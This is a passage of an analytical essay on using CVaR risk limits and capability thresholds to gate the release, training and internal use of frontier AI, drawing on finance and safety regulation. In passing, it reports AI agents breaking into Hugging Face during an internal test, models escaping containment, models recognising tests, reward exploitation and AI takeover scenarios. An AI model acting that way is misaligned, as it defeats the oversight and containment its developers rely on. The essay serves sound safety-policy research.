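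Giving M a finite value doesn't help much. Suppose the developer values each of 8 billion lives at $10m, which makes M $80 quadrillion. The $20bn limit then allows a probability of extinction of at most 1 in 400 million. At $1m per life, it allows 1 in 40 million. Neither valuation counts future generations, which some philosophers think matter most.

Extinction would also outweigh every other loss in the calculation. At $10m per life, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction adds $8,000bn to CVaR, compared with $10bn from the $100bn outcome in the invented release. The result would depend almost entirely on a contested dollar value for a life and a tiny probability, and the developer would learn nothing about the losses it has some hope of estimating.

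The usual approach is to leave outcomes such as extinction out of the CVaR calculation and cap their probability separately. The all-or-nothing case supports this, because when the only possible loss has a fixed size, a CVaR limit is already a cap on its probability. Assigning a loss value to extinction therefore sets that cap indirectly, and it is better to set it openly.

The 166 experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also favours several risk thresholds, ranging from catastrophe to extinction, in its August 2026 policy proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*.

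A separate cap on the probability of extinction still implies a value for human life. For the CVaR limit in the example to allow the same probability as a cap of one in a million, M would have to be $200,000bn, or $25,000 for each person alive. If the developer values a life at $10m when it estimates other losses, its extinction cap is 400 times looser than the one its CVaR limit implies. That doesn't prove the cap wrong, but the developer should have to explain the difference.

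The developer must also decide which outcomes fall under the probability cap. Extinction is a clear case, but loss of control is likely to happen in stages. The AI Futures Project contrasts late markers, such as the deaths of more than a billion people, with early ones, such as a chief executive no longer being able to turn off the company's own data centre. Governments may have lost the power to intervene long before a late marker appears. The group finds the early markers more promising but concedes that they are vaguer and harder to agree on. A developer could reasonably put the early markers under the cap and keep recoverable disasters, even very large ones, in the CVaR calculation.

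Risk limits in other industries provide some guidance on how low the cap should be, but they use different units. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. For an aircraft in the air all year, that is roughly 1 in 110,000 a year. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, according to Koessler and colleagues.

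*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* argues persuasively that people should tolerate much less risk of extinction than of a skyscraper collapsing, because extinction leaves no second chances. But the paper also warns about rules that ask for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments", and a very low cap on risk encourages such estimates if nobody can check them.

### A ceiling on monthly risk

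The AI Futures Project's example of a limit is far higher than any of these. The government would require each frontier company to keep the existential risk from its activities below 1% per month. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk, and a weighted average of their estimates would determine whether the company meets the limit. Unlike a release gate, the limit would cover everything the company does, including training and internal use, so it could force a pause in any of these activities.

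The 1% is a hazard, meaning the chance that the catastrophe happens this month given that it hasn't happened yet. A company that stayed at the ceiling for a year would have about an 11% chance (1 − 0.99¹²) of causing the catastrophe. If three companies did so independently, the chance that at least one would cause it would be about 30%.

The AI Futures Project calls this threshold "enormously high" and itself compares it with aviation. It set the threshold by asking what the United States could achieve alone without losing its lead over China. In its worked example, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation based on risk assessments reduces that chance to around 40%. Spread over time and three companies, the remaining risk averages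 roughly 1% per company per month. The group therefore based the threshold on what it thinks is achievable, without claiming that 1% is acceptable.

The group prefers a risk ceiling to cruder limits on computing power because a ceiling would reward whatever makes AI safer, such as withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a safer design. The group also admits that the assessments would be subjective, that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked.

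### Can a ceiling and a deadline both hold?

A strict ceiling might take so long to meet that a rival catches up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this conflict. A laboratory divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, between serving customers, making AI more capable and safety research. The monthly hazard is:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

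State hazard comes from operating a model of a given ability, and step hazard comes from advancing to a more capable one. Each increase of 0.69 in S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves the hazard, and knowledge gained from early models still reduces the hazard from later ones. The regulator has to set the rules before anyone knows how productive safety research is.

Gan takes the 18-month timetable and the 75% risk from the AI Futures Project. Under the deadline, no stage of development can arrive more than 12 months late, so the whole process can take at most 30 months. The hazard ceiling is 4.9% a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each.

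Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety, for a total of 17.2 months. That fits within 30 months, but if research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, the halvings take too long and no policy can keep both promises.

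A policy that Gan calls "learn-then-replay" keeps both if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed level. For the first year, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety. It then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so this takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. Between 0.57 and 0.69, the model does not show whether any policy would work.

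At 0.69, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers get nothing for the full 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value of five years of service. The policy also depends heavily on early safety lessons remaining useful. If half of that knowledge is lost as models advance, the policy would work only if research were more productive than Gan assumes.

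It would be a mistake to credit the ceiling alone with the fall from 75% to 8%. At the assumed productivity, Gan's results for four policies are:

| Policy | Total chance of catastrophe | Stays under the monthly ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | No |
| Slow down only as much as the ceiling requires | 64.5% | Yes |
| Pause for a year at the start, moving research computing power to safety, then replay | 15% | No |
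| Learn-then-replay, with all spare computing power on safety | 2% | Yes |

The year-long pause exceeds the ceiling near the end but carries less than a quarter of the total risk of the policy that only complies with it. A hazard exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would add up to a 77.2% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. If safety research is weak, slowing down to meet the ceiling can increase the total risk, because the laboratory spends more months operating dangerous AI models. In one version of the risk model, where research is a quarter as productive as assumed, the ceiling raises the risk from 75% to 95% and delays development by 52 months.

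These numbers are not forecasts. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgment, and Gan derived the productivity of safety research from the same group's 40% figure by assuming that the group's proposed regulation amounts to a 12-month pause. Gan also cites much lower estimates, such as the medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. Lower starting risks leave the 0.57 and 0.69 bounds unchanged, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. The feasibility of both promises depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of a takeover, which nobody has measured.

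CVaR would not help choose among the four policies. Each leaves more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, so at the 99% tail level all four have a CVaR equal to the full loss M. Gan suggests that a budget for the hazard accumulated over the whole period would limit the total probability directly. A developer could do the same for its extinction cap by setting one probability for the whole period the release decision covers and counting every month's risk against it.

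## How would a limit on conditional value-at-risk work as a release or pause rule?

A limit on CVaR becomes a release gate once the developer has also decided how to calculate the loss and what to do when the evidence leaves the answer open. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the unit of loss, the period and the comparison case.
2. Model the distribution of losses with the planned safeguards in place.
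3. Fix the tail level α, the loss limit B and the statistical confidence 1−δ before seeing any results.
4. Compute a lower and an upper bound on CVaR.
5. Release, restrict or pause, depending on where the bounds lie relative to B.

### Defining the loss in advance

Criminals will carry out cyberattacks next year whether or not the developer releases its model, so the loss must be measured as harm with the release minus harm without it. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating this difference in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

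The world without the release is hard to define. It could include no current AI systems, all of them, or only those of competitors. Including models that competitors are expected to release later would make the developer's release appear to add the least risk, because the risk from competitors' carelessness would already be in the baseline. The rule could therefore count only models already available on the day of the decision.

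The result also depends on whether the developer subtracts before or after calculating CVaR. Suppose a release would help defenders prevent one $100bn attack, which otherwise has a 0.1% chance of happening, but would enable a different attack with the same cost and probability. CVaR is the same with and without the release, so subtracting one from the other gives zero. If the developer instead takes the difference in losses within each possible outcome and then averages the worst 1%, the result is about $10bn, because in almost 0.1% of outcomes the release causes an attack that would not have happened otherwise. CVaR is subadditive, so the second figure is never lower than the first. It is the safer choice for a gate, but it depends on an untestable assumption about which attacks would have happened anyway.

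Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period may suit the yearly business cycle, but note that developing a biological weapon can take several years, which would put it outside that period. A developer could address this by setting two periods, such as one year of access to the model and five years in which resulting harm counts. The developer also needs a rule for deciding which harms the model caused. Koessler and colleagues give the example of counting only direct effects, which would include an attack by a user but exclude harm to workers whose jobs AI replaces.

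The loss model then describes one specific release, defined by the version of the AI model, its safeguards and its terms of access. Building this loss model is the hardest step, because it has to cover catastrophes that have never happened.

The developer should choose α, B and 1−δ before it knows the results, because changing any one of them afterwards could let a failing model pass. In the version of the invented release where the $100bn loss has a probability of 0.2%, CVaR is $20.8bn at the 99% tail level, just over the $20bn limit, but $10.5bn at the 98% level. A developer that could choose the tail level after seeing these results could plausibly argue for 98% and pass the model.

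### Three outcomes

The decision depends on the bounds and ignores the best guess:

- If the upper bound is at most B, the developer releases the model.
- If the lower bound is above B, it pauses the release.
- If B lies between the bounds, it restricts the release or holds it back while it gathers evidence.

Suppose each bound has 95% confidence. A release whose true CVaR is above B can pass only if the upper bound falls below the true value, which happens at most 5% of the time. For the same reason, the gate pauses an acceptable release at most 5% of the time. Both guarantees depend on the assumptions behind the bounds.

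In the running example, nearly all the uncertainty concerns p, the probability of the $100bn loss. If the $1bn loss keeps its probability of 1% and p is no higher than 1%, then:

CVaR = $1bn + p × $9,900bn

At p = 0.1%, this gives $10.9bn, as before. CVaR reaches the $20bn limit when p is about 0.192%, or 1 in 521. The decision therefore depends on whether the evidence can show that the probability of catastrophe is below 0.192%.

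| Range of p that the evidence leaves open | Bounds on CVaR | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% to 0.15% | $6.0bn to $15.9bn | Release |
| 0.02% to 0.4% | $3.0bn to $40.6bn | Restrict or hold |
| 0.25% to 0.8% | $25.8bn to $80.2bn | Pause the release |

The first two rows can both have a best guess of $10.9bn. A gate based only on the best guess would allow release in both cases, although the evidence in the second row is compatible with a CVaR of twice the limit. Achieving a narrow range in practice is a separate problem for developers, and a serious one when probabilities are this small.

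### The closest published procedure

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues at Scale AI come closest to publishing such a gate in *READY or Not* (2026). READY is their procedure for deciding whether a business can use an AI agent for a particular task. It finds the cheapest arrangement of human review that reaches a target success rate on one set of cases, then tests that arrangement, unchanged, on held-out cases. The agent qualifies only if a lower bound on the success rate reaches the target.

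The team tested this on 16 agent systems and 750 audits of patient records. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at a 76% success rate, however, GPT-5.4 needed humans to review 39.2% of its audits, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. This suggests that Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which audits needed checking. Two models with similar test scores can likewise carry different risks once safeguards are in place, which is a reason to apply a release gate to the model and its safeguards together.

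An appendix extends READY to tasks where some failures are much worse than others. The evaluators specify α, B, 1−δ and how they will measure loss before they look at the held-back results. They estimate CVaR with the minimum formula, then bootstrap an upper bound. To do this, they draw cases at random from the held-back set, allowing repeats, to form a new set of the same size, and calculate its CVaR. They repeat this many times and use a high percentile of the results as the upper bound. The agent passes only if that bound is at most B.

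They also have to disclose how many observations the tail estimate effectively rests on. If there are too few for a precise bound, the verdict is "insufficient evidence" and B stays unchanged. This disclosure would be informative for a release gate. READY's clinical study held back 375 cases, so at a tail level of 99%, the worst 1% would be fewer than four cases.

With so few cases, bootstrapping can be badly wrong, because redrawing the same cases never produces a loss larger than the largest one observed. If a developer could watch 375 independent copies of the invented release for a year, there would be a 69% chance that none of them suffered the $100bn loss. The bootstrapped upper bound on CVaR would then be at most $1bn, although the true CVaR is $10.9bn.

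Chatrath and colleagues also require anyone who changes the arrangement after seeing it fail to test the new version on fresh cases. Fresh tests would not be enough for a release gate, because repeated attempts raise the chance of a wrong pass. If a developer adjusts an unacceptable model ten times and each new test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 40%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the developer could plan for ten attempts and allow each a 0.5% chance of a wrong pass.

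READY's way of handling an unmeasured quantity would also transfer well. The clinical study did not measure how often human reviewers reach the right answer, so READY assumes a figure. Lowering it from 90% to 80% raised the average share of audits that needed review from 53% to 76%. READY therefore reports the lowest reviewer accuracy at which an arrangement would still qualify. A developer could similarly report how effective its safeguards must be to meet the limit. If the $100bn loss would have a probability of 1% without safeguards, they must prevent at least 81% of such catastrophes to bring p down to 0.192%. Outsiders could then focus on whether the safeguards are that effective.

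READY was designed for business tasks, where each audit is one outcome and a company can collect hundreds. Its results apply to the kind of cases and the version of the system tested. Releasing a model for a year produces a single outcome, so the appendix can guide the design of a gate's rules but doesn't provide evidence about catastrophe.

### When the evidence does not settle the question

If B lies between the bounds, the developer can reduce the loss by limiting access, capping the number of users and strengthening safeguards, improve the evidence through more testing and outside review, or do both.

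A restricted release is a new release with its own loss distribution, so the rule should require its upper bound to be at most B. Otherwise "restrict" could be used to release any model whose risks are poorly understood. In the second row of the table, p could be as high as 0.4%, so the restrictions must cut it by at least 52% to reach 0.192%. Capping users at 48% of the expected number would achieve this if the chance of an attack were proportional to the number of users. It probably isn't, since a criminal group that badly wants the model will try to be among the first to sign up. Vetting customers could reduce the risk much more than admitting the same number of people first come, first served.

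If no restricted version passes, the developer holds the release. More evidence alone may end a hold, because the true CVaR may already be below B. A pause follows evidence that CVaR is too high, so to end it the developer has to change the model, its safeguards or its terms of access. OpenAI's delay of its largest planned training run in August 2026 resembled a hold, since the company said it was waiting for "more evidence of alignment".

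A written safety case can also help settle the question. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie each case to the context in which the developer will deploy the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about both developing and deploying a system. It also treats deployment as a matter of degree, from access through a developer's own servers to publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer could therefore write a separate case for each restricted version.

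In a CVaR gate, the safety case would defend the assumptions behind the bounds. The developer would argue, for example, that its list of scenarios leaves out no major route to catastrophe, that its testers drew out the model's full abilities, and that safeguards that worked in tests will work against determined attackers. If outside reviewers reject one of these assumptions, the developer has to recompute the bounds with a less favourable one. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps of a biological attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step is less able to steer the total towards the answer the company wants.

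The September 2026 statement on safety cases for training from OpenAI also contains specific guidelines. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists what they would have developers do:

- avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their training tasks
- track how often models recognize that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress
- use versions of the model from the current run to look for gaps in its containment
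- store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter afterwards
- monitor agents live, with alerts that reach a person on call and automatically pause the affected run

The threshold for recognizing tests would matter most for a CVaR gate. If a model behaves well because it detects the test, the results are weak evidence of its behaviour in use, and the bounds computed from them could be far too low. However, none of the listed measures requires an estimate of loss, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning.

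### Training and internal use

Pausing a release does not prevent harm from a model that the developer continues to train or use. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and no decision about public release would have prevented it.

A release gate compares releasing the model with not releasing it, so it cannot capture losses from internal use if the developer will use the model internally either way. Suppose internal use has a 0.3% chance of causing a $100bn loss, perhaps because thieves copy the model or because it escapes and attacks other companies. With no other losses, the CVaR of internal use is $30bn. The release could still pass with a CVaR of $10.9bn, and pausing it would not reduce the $30bn.

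A gate for training or internal use therefore has to compare going ahead with not going ahead. Its loss model needs to account for how many copies of the model run, for how long, and which tools and networks they can reach, rather than the number of customers. The safeguards also differ. OpenAI says it relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and increasingly on alignment and other controls as the model gains wider access. A loss model for training thus depends heavily on the chance that containment fails, which tests on a finished product do not measure.

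That chance is easy to underestimate. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that when OpenAI looked for ways out of its own isolated systems, it found previously unknown software flaws as well as configuration mistakes.

A developer can also reach different decisions about release and training. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models covered by the September training pause. OpenAI cancelled its release but hoped to train later models from the same base. Under a CVaR gate, the company would have needed one set of bounds for the release and another for the further training.

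OpenAI already separates the two decisions to some extent, because its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessment to released models and, in some cases, to internal use, where it covers the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A CVaR limit for internal use would also have to cover theft and misuse by employees.

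Estimating annual loss takes too long to stop an agent that is breaking out, so training also needs a faster rule. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes one. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

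### Deriving capability thresholds from the limit

Estimating CVaR again for every model would be slow and open to dispute. Koessler and colleagues propose doing most of the estimation in advance. The developer, or a regulator, first sets a risk threshold. It then builds risk models, which describe how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and uses them to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers only have to check whether a new model has reached it.

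With a CVaR limit, this becomes a search for the highest acceptable test score. For a given set of safeguards s:

c* = the highest score c at which CVaR(L | c, s) ≤ B

This assumes that CVaR rises with the score. To be cautious, the developer would use the upper bound on CVaR instead of CVaR itself.

Suppose the invented release scores 50 out of 100 on a test of hacking ability, and every 10 further points double the probability of the $100bn loss. If the developer knows that this probability is 0.1% at a score of 50, it reaches 0.187% at 59 and 0.2% at 60. CVaR is then $19.5bn at 59 and $20.8bn at 60. Only the first is within the limit, so the capability threshold is 59. If the evidence at a score of 50 cannot rule out a probability as high as 0.4%, the threshold falls to 39, and the release exceeds it. Safeguards that halve the probability at every score raise the threshold by 10 points.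 The result is the kind of rule developers already have, with a stated reason for each number.

Koessler and colleagues argue that expressing risk thresholds in one unit would also make rules for different dangers consistent. Otherwise, a developer might tolerate far more risk from hacking than from biological weapons without noticing. If several dangers share one overall limit, each needs a smaller limit of its own. American rocket-launch regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, then replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A developer could divide its $20bn limit between dangers, with perhaps $12bn for cyberattacks and $8bn for biological attacks. If each stayed within its share, the total CVaR would stay within $20bn, because CVaR is subadditive.

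They stop short of a strict rule, though. In their view, risk thresholds should inform decisions and the choice of capability thresholds without determining either, at least until risk estimates become more reliable. They give several reasons:

- There is little data on past incidents, so estimates rest mostly on models and expert judgment.
- Rare catastrophes and dangers nobody has thought of are the hardest to estimate, and AI may pose both.
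- Developers know what their models can do, while governments know more about attackers and weak points in society, so neither has the full picture.
- A strict limit rewards developers for producing low estimates, which the uncertainty makes easy.
- Setting the limit requires contested judgments, such as the value of a life and how cautious to be.

They would let an exceeded threshold trigger a response short of an automatic halt. The developer might have to notify its board or a regulator, which could have a veto, or run more evaluations with outsiders.

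Many industries use a softer rule for intermediate risks. Risks above an upper threshold are unacceptable. Between that threshold and a lower one, companies must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The gate's middle outcome is different because it covers risks of uncertain size rather than moderate size. A developer could use both rules, and require further reductions even when a release's upper bound is below B.

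The three-outcome gate partly addresses the objection about unreliable estimates, because a developer that reports its uncertainty honestly gets wider bounds, which make a release harder to justify. It does not address the objection about incentives, because a developer that leaves a scenario out of its loss model gets low, narrow bounds. This is a good reason to make passing the gate necessary but not sufficient for a release.

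### Enforcing the limit after release

Monitoring could catch some of these errors once the model is in use. The method that Chen and colleagues developed for CVaR adjusts a system automatically as losses come in. Applied to toxic text, it controls a setting λ that determines how permissive the system is. After each text, it computes a cost from the loss L and a running estimate η of VaR, then moves the setting by a step whose size depends on γ:

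cost = η + (L − η)⁺ / (1 − α)

new λ = old λ − γ × (cost − B)

The penalty for each text comes from the minimum formula, with that text's loss in place of the expected value. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, B is 0.3, η is 0.2 and the tail level is 99%. A harmless text has a penalty of 0.2, so λ rises by 0.1γ and the system becomes slightly more permissive. A text with a loss of 0.9 has a penalty of 0.2 + 0.7/0.01 = 70.2, so λ falls by 69.9γ. If η stayed the same, undoing that decrease would take 699 harmless texts. In the full method, η also adapts to the losses so far.

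Chen and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the CVaR of the losses that actually occurred is at most B plus a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. This holds even if an adversary chooses the losses, which suits a system that people are actively trying to break. But the guarantee needs many rounds to become useful in the far tail. With losses between 0 and 1 and a tail level of 99%, their formula brings the margin down to 0.1 only after more than 600 million rounds. This is the worst case, and control may be much tighter in practice. A chatbot with many users can reach that number if each round is one text, but no release can reach it if each round is a year.

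The method fails for a first irreversible loss because it responds to losses after they happen. Suppose a developer adjusts access to its model every week, with a $20bn limit on the CVaR of weekly losses, and a $100bn catastrophe happens in the third week. The controller cuts access in the fourth. After 52 weeks, the worst 1% is about half a week, all of it from the week of the catastrophe, so the realized CVaR is $100bn. If no further losses occur, it falls to $20bn after 500 weeks, or nearly ten years. The controller then meets its target even though the $100bn has not been recovered, and after an extinction there would be no later weeks to average.

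The method also needs to observe the loss in every round, but harm from a stolen model or a slowly developed pathogen may appear years later. It requires a setting that minimizes the loss, such as switching the system off, but the developer has no such setting for a stolen copy.

Monitoring is more useful for events that come before a catastrophe. A developer could score how much each answer would help an attacker and control the CVaR of that score, for which it would have plenty of data. Koessler and colleagues also recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. The developer could specify in advance which findings would reopen the release decision, such as a new way to bypass its safeguards or evidence that they stop fewer than the 81% of catastrophes it had assumed. It would then recompute the bounds and restrict or withdraw the model if the upper bound exceeded B. Chatrath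 and colleagues also consider monitoring important for deciding when an agent must requalify, but leave the design of such triggers to others. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot withdraw them, so before release its upper bound must cover whatever anyone might do with the model during the whole period in which harm counts.

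## How should the tail level and the loss limit be set?

The example has so far used a tail level of 99% and a loss limit of $20bn without justifying either. A developer has to choose them together, because the tail level α changes how strict a given limit is. The table gives the invented release's CVaR at three tail levels. The last column is for a simpler release whose only possible loss is $100bn, and shows the highest probability of that loss that a $20bn limit would accept.

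| Tail level | CVaR of the invented release | Highest accepted probability of a lone $100bn loss |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $2.2bn | 1% |
| 99% | $10.9bn | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | $100bn | 0.02% |

The invented release passes at 95% and 99% and fails at 99.9%, although its risks are the same in every row.

When losses are rare enough to fit inside the tail, the strictness of the gate depends on the product (1−α)B. A $20bn limit at 99% gives a product of $0.2bn. A $4bn limit at 95% gives the same product, so both cap the probability of the lone $100bn loss at 0.2%.

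The two gates still differ in other ways. A low tail level includes routine harm in CVaR. If the invented release also causes $0.5bn of routine harm in years that would otherwise have no loss, CVaR at 95% rises from $2.2bn to $2.6bn, while CVaR at 99% stays the same. The problem with a very high tail level is that CVaR stops rising with the catastrophe's probability once the catastrophe fills the tail. At 99.9%, that happens at a probability of only 0.1%.

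The tail should therefore be wider than the catastrophe probabilities that the gate is used to distinguish, but narrow enough to exclude everyday harm. For a gate whose outcome depends on probabilities near 0.2%, a 99% level meets both conditions and requires less data than a 99.9% level.

A loss limit also needs a time period. If the invented release carried the same independent risk every year for five years, its CVaR at 99% would be about $51bn over the five years. Over one month it would be $0.9bn, assuming the risk is spread evenly. The developer also has to say which activity the limit covers. A company that makes ten releases a year can impose far more risk under a $20bn limit on each release than under a $20bn limit on everything it does.

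### What banks and insurers chose

Financial regulators have already picked tail levels. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, used to base the capital that banks hold against trading losses on 99% VaR. Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) proposed switching to 97.5% expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, because VaR cannot capture tail risk. The committee expected the lower level to cover a broadly similar amount of risk and to give results that are generally more stable and often less sensitive to extreme outliers. The current rules, in the committee's *Internal models approach*, keep the 97.5% level.

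European insurers still use VaR. Under the EU's Solvency II rules, an insurer's required capital corresponds to its 99.5% VaR over one year, according to *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority. That is enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

Switzerland bases its capital requirement for insurers on 99% expected shortfall over one year. The Federal Office of Private Insurance's *Technical document on the Swiss Solvency Test* (2006) gives much the same reason as the Basel Committee for using it instead of VaR. The requirement is meant to ensure that, after one of the worst 1% of years, an insurer has on average enough capital left for someone else to take over its policies and pay the policyholders.

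These rules look almost equally strict when losses follow a bell curve, but they give very different results for the invented release:

| Rule | Measure | Bell curve: standard deviations above the mean | Invented release, over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, before the reform | 99% VaR | 2.33 | $1bn |
| Basel, now | 97.5% CVaR | 2.34 | $4.4bn |
| Solvency II | 99.5% VaR | 2.58 | $1bn |
| Swiss Solvency Test | 99% CVaR | 2.67 | $10.9bn |

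So a developer cannot justify a 97.5% level just by noting that banks use it. If it switched from 99% to 97.5% and kept the $20bn limit, the highest acceptable probability of the $100bn loss would rise from 0.192% to 0.49%. Lower sensitivity to extreme outliers is also a doubtful advantage for a gate whose purpose is to catch them.

Basel's way of choosing the period is more useful to copy. Its rules once assumed that a bank could get out of any trading position within ten days. In the financial crisis, banks had to hold positions for much longer and lost heavily. The rules now assign each type of risk a period of 10 to 120 days, depending on how long a bank would need to get out of it in a stressed market. By the same reasoning, the period for an AI release should reflect how fast the developer can withdraw the model and how long the harm takes to appear.

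However, none of these rules contains anything like the loss limit B. They convert the tail measure into a capital requirement, so a bank can take more risk if it holds more capital. This works because capital can absorb financial losses. If a Swiss insurer runs short of capital, the supervisor can make it cut its risks or transfer its policies to another company, as FINMA's *The Swiss Solvency Test* (2018) explains. Capital cannot undo the harm to the victims of a pandemic. Finance therefore offers precedents for α and the period, but a developer has to look elsewhere for B.

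### What aviation and nuclear regulators chose

Safety regulators limit the probability of specified accidents. Aviation's limit, for example, is 1 in a billion per flight-hour, and British nuclear regulation's is 1 in 10,000 a year. Both fields also allow faults with milder consequences to be more likely. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* shows that American aviation guidance lets a fault that slightly adds to the crew's workload occur as often as once in 1,000 flight-hours, but limits a fault that could seriously injure a few passengers to once in 10 million. British nuclear rules limit a fault's off-site radiation dose to 1 millisievert if the fault is likelier than 1 in 1,000 a year, but allow 100 millisieverts if it is rarer than 1 in 10,000.

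A developer that wants to borrow one of these limits has a wide range to choose from. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable probabilities from one in a million a year, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion a year, a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. A developer looking for a lenient precedent could choose one 100,000 times looser than the strictest.

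Regulators also disagree about how much worse a larger accident is. Dutch nuclear rules require an accident that kills ten times as many people to be 100 times less likely, whereas a CVaR limit requires it to be only ten times less likely. A developer that shares the Dutch aversion to large accidents would need a stricter cap on the probability of the largest losses alongside its CVaR limit.

### How far the analogies hold

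Banks must calculate expected shortfall every day and regularly compare their forecasts with what happened. In a year of about 250 trading days, a bank should see around six days in the worst 2.5%. A developer that measures annual losses would wait 40 years, on average, for one such year, and by then its models would be very different. The Swiss insurance supervisor warned that its own test has this problem, because calling something a once-in-a-century event makes sense only if the risk stays the same for a century, which may be true of meteorites but not of neck injuries in car accidents.

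Experts whom the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD AI Unit brought together at the AI Action Summit, including people from the nuclear and aviation industries, doubted that similar limits would work for AI. They pointed out that aircraft engineers know the main ways a design can fail and can test many of the parts separately, while AI models are newer, change constantly and have an enormous range of uses. Others at the meeting replied that nuclear power was also new when its thresholds were first discussed.

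The reply is correct but incomplete. A society can decide how much risk to accept from a technology before it has any experience with it, because that decision is about values. But experience matters for showing that a particular model meets the limit. The aviation analogy therefore supports having a limit much more strongly than it supports believing a developer that claims to be under it.

### Benefits, costs and who bears the risk

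Koessler and colleagues find that regulators mainly set acceptable levels of risk by looking at the risks people already take, copying other industries, or weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied other industries, and many use the same limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million a year. But AI's benefits may be unlike those of any other industry, so Koessler and colleagues think it may be necessary to compare its costs and benefits directly.

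A model's benefits could justify a higher limit, because blocking a useful model can also do harm, for instance by delaying a medical treatment. Shipping regulators accounted for benefits by calculating aviation's benefit to society per death, with company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applying that ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo based on a meeting of experts, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) also want benefits to count, but warn that nobody can yet measure them well enough for a sound comparison.

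An average benefit cannot determine B by itself, because someone must also decide how much extra weight the worst outcomes deserve. Suppose the invented release brings $2bn in benefits. That exceeds both its expected loss of $0.11bn and the $1.01bn expected loss of the version with a $1,000bn catastrophe. Both versions would pass a comparison of averages, although the second has a CVaR of $100.9bn.

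The benefits of a release should be counted when the limit is set. A developer that subtracts them again when it compares a release with the limit counts them twice, and it has an incentive to be optimistic about its own product.

The limit could be looser where risk is expensive to reduce, since a limit that nobody can afford to meet is effectively a ban, but this would reward developers that are bad at safety engineering. The alternative is to leave the limit alone and apply the "as low as reasonably practicable" rule to releases that pass. Suppose a safeguard would halve the probability of the $100bn loss, from 0.1% to 0.05%. It would lower the expected loss by $50m and CVaR from $10.9bn to about $6bn. If it costs $30m, the developer should clearly add it. If it costs $200m, the answer depends on whether four times the expected saving is "grossly disproportionate". Critics of this approach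 object to the vagueness of that term, and some think it leads to excessive caution.

A loss limit set as a dollar total treats harm to a paying customer and harm to a bystander alike, but many regulators distinguish between such groups. American rules for rocket launches allow a risk of death or serious injury of 1 in 100,000 per launch for the most exposed worker and 1 in 1,000,000 for the most exposed member of the public. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. The usual argument for such differences is consent. Launch staff chose their job and are paid for it, whereas people who would die in an epidemic that a model helped to start may never have used the model. A developer could set a separate, lower limit on harm to people outside its customer base, although they would probably account for nearly all the loss from catastrophic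 misuse anyway.

### Who should set the limit?

Companies currently set the tail level and the loss limit by default. Caputo and colleagues call this an important political question that regulators have left to developers. The arrangement has advantages, since a developer knows its model best and can revise a limit quickly without waiting for a law. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds now, partly to gain practice. But most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, which gives the company a reason to set the limit too high.

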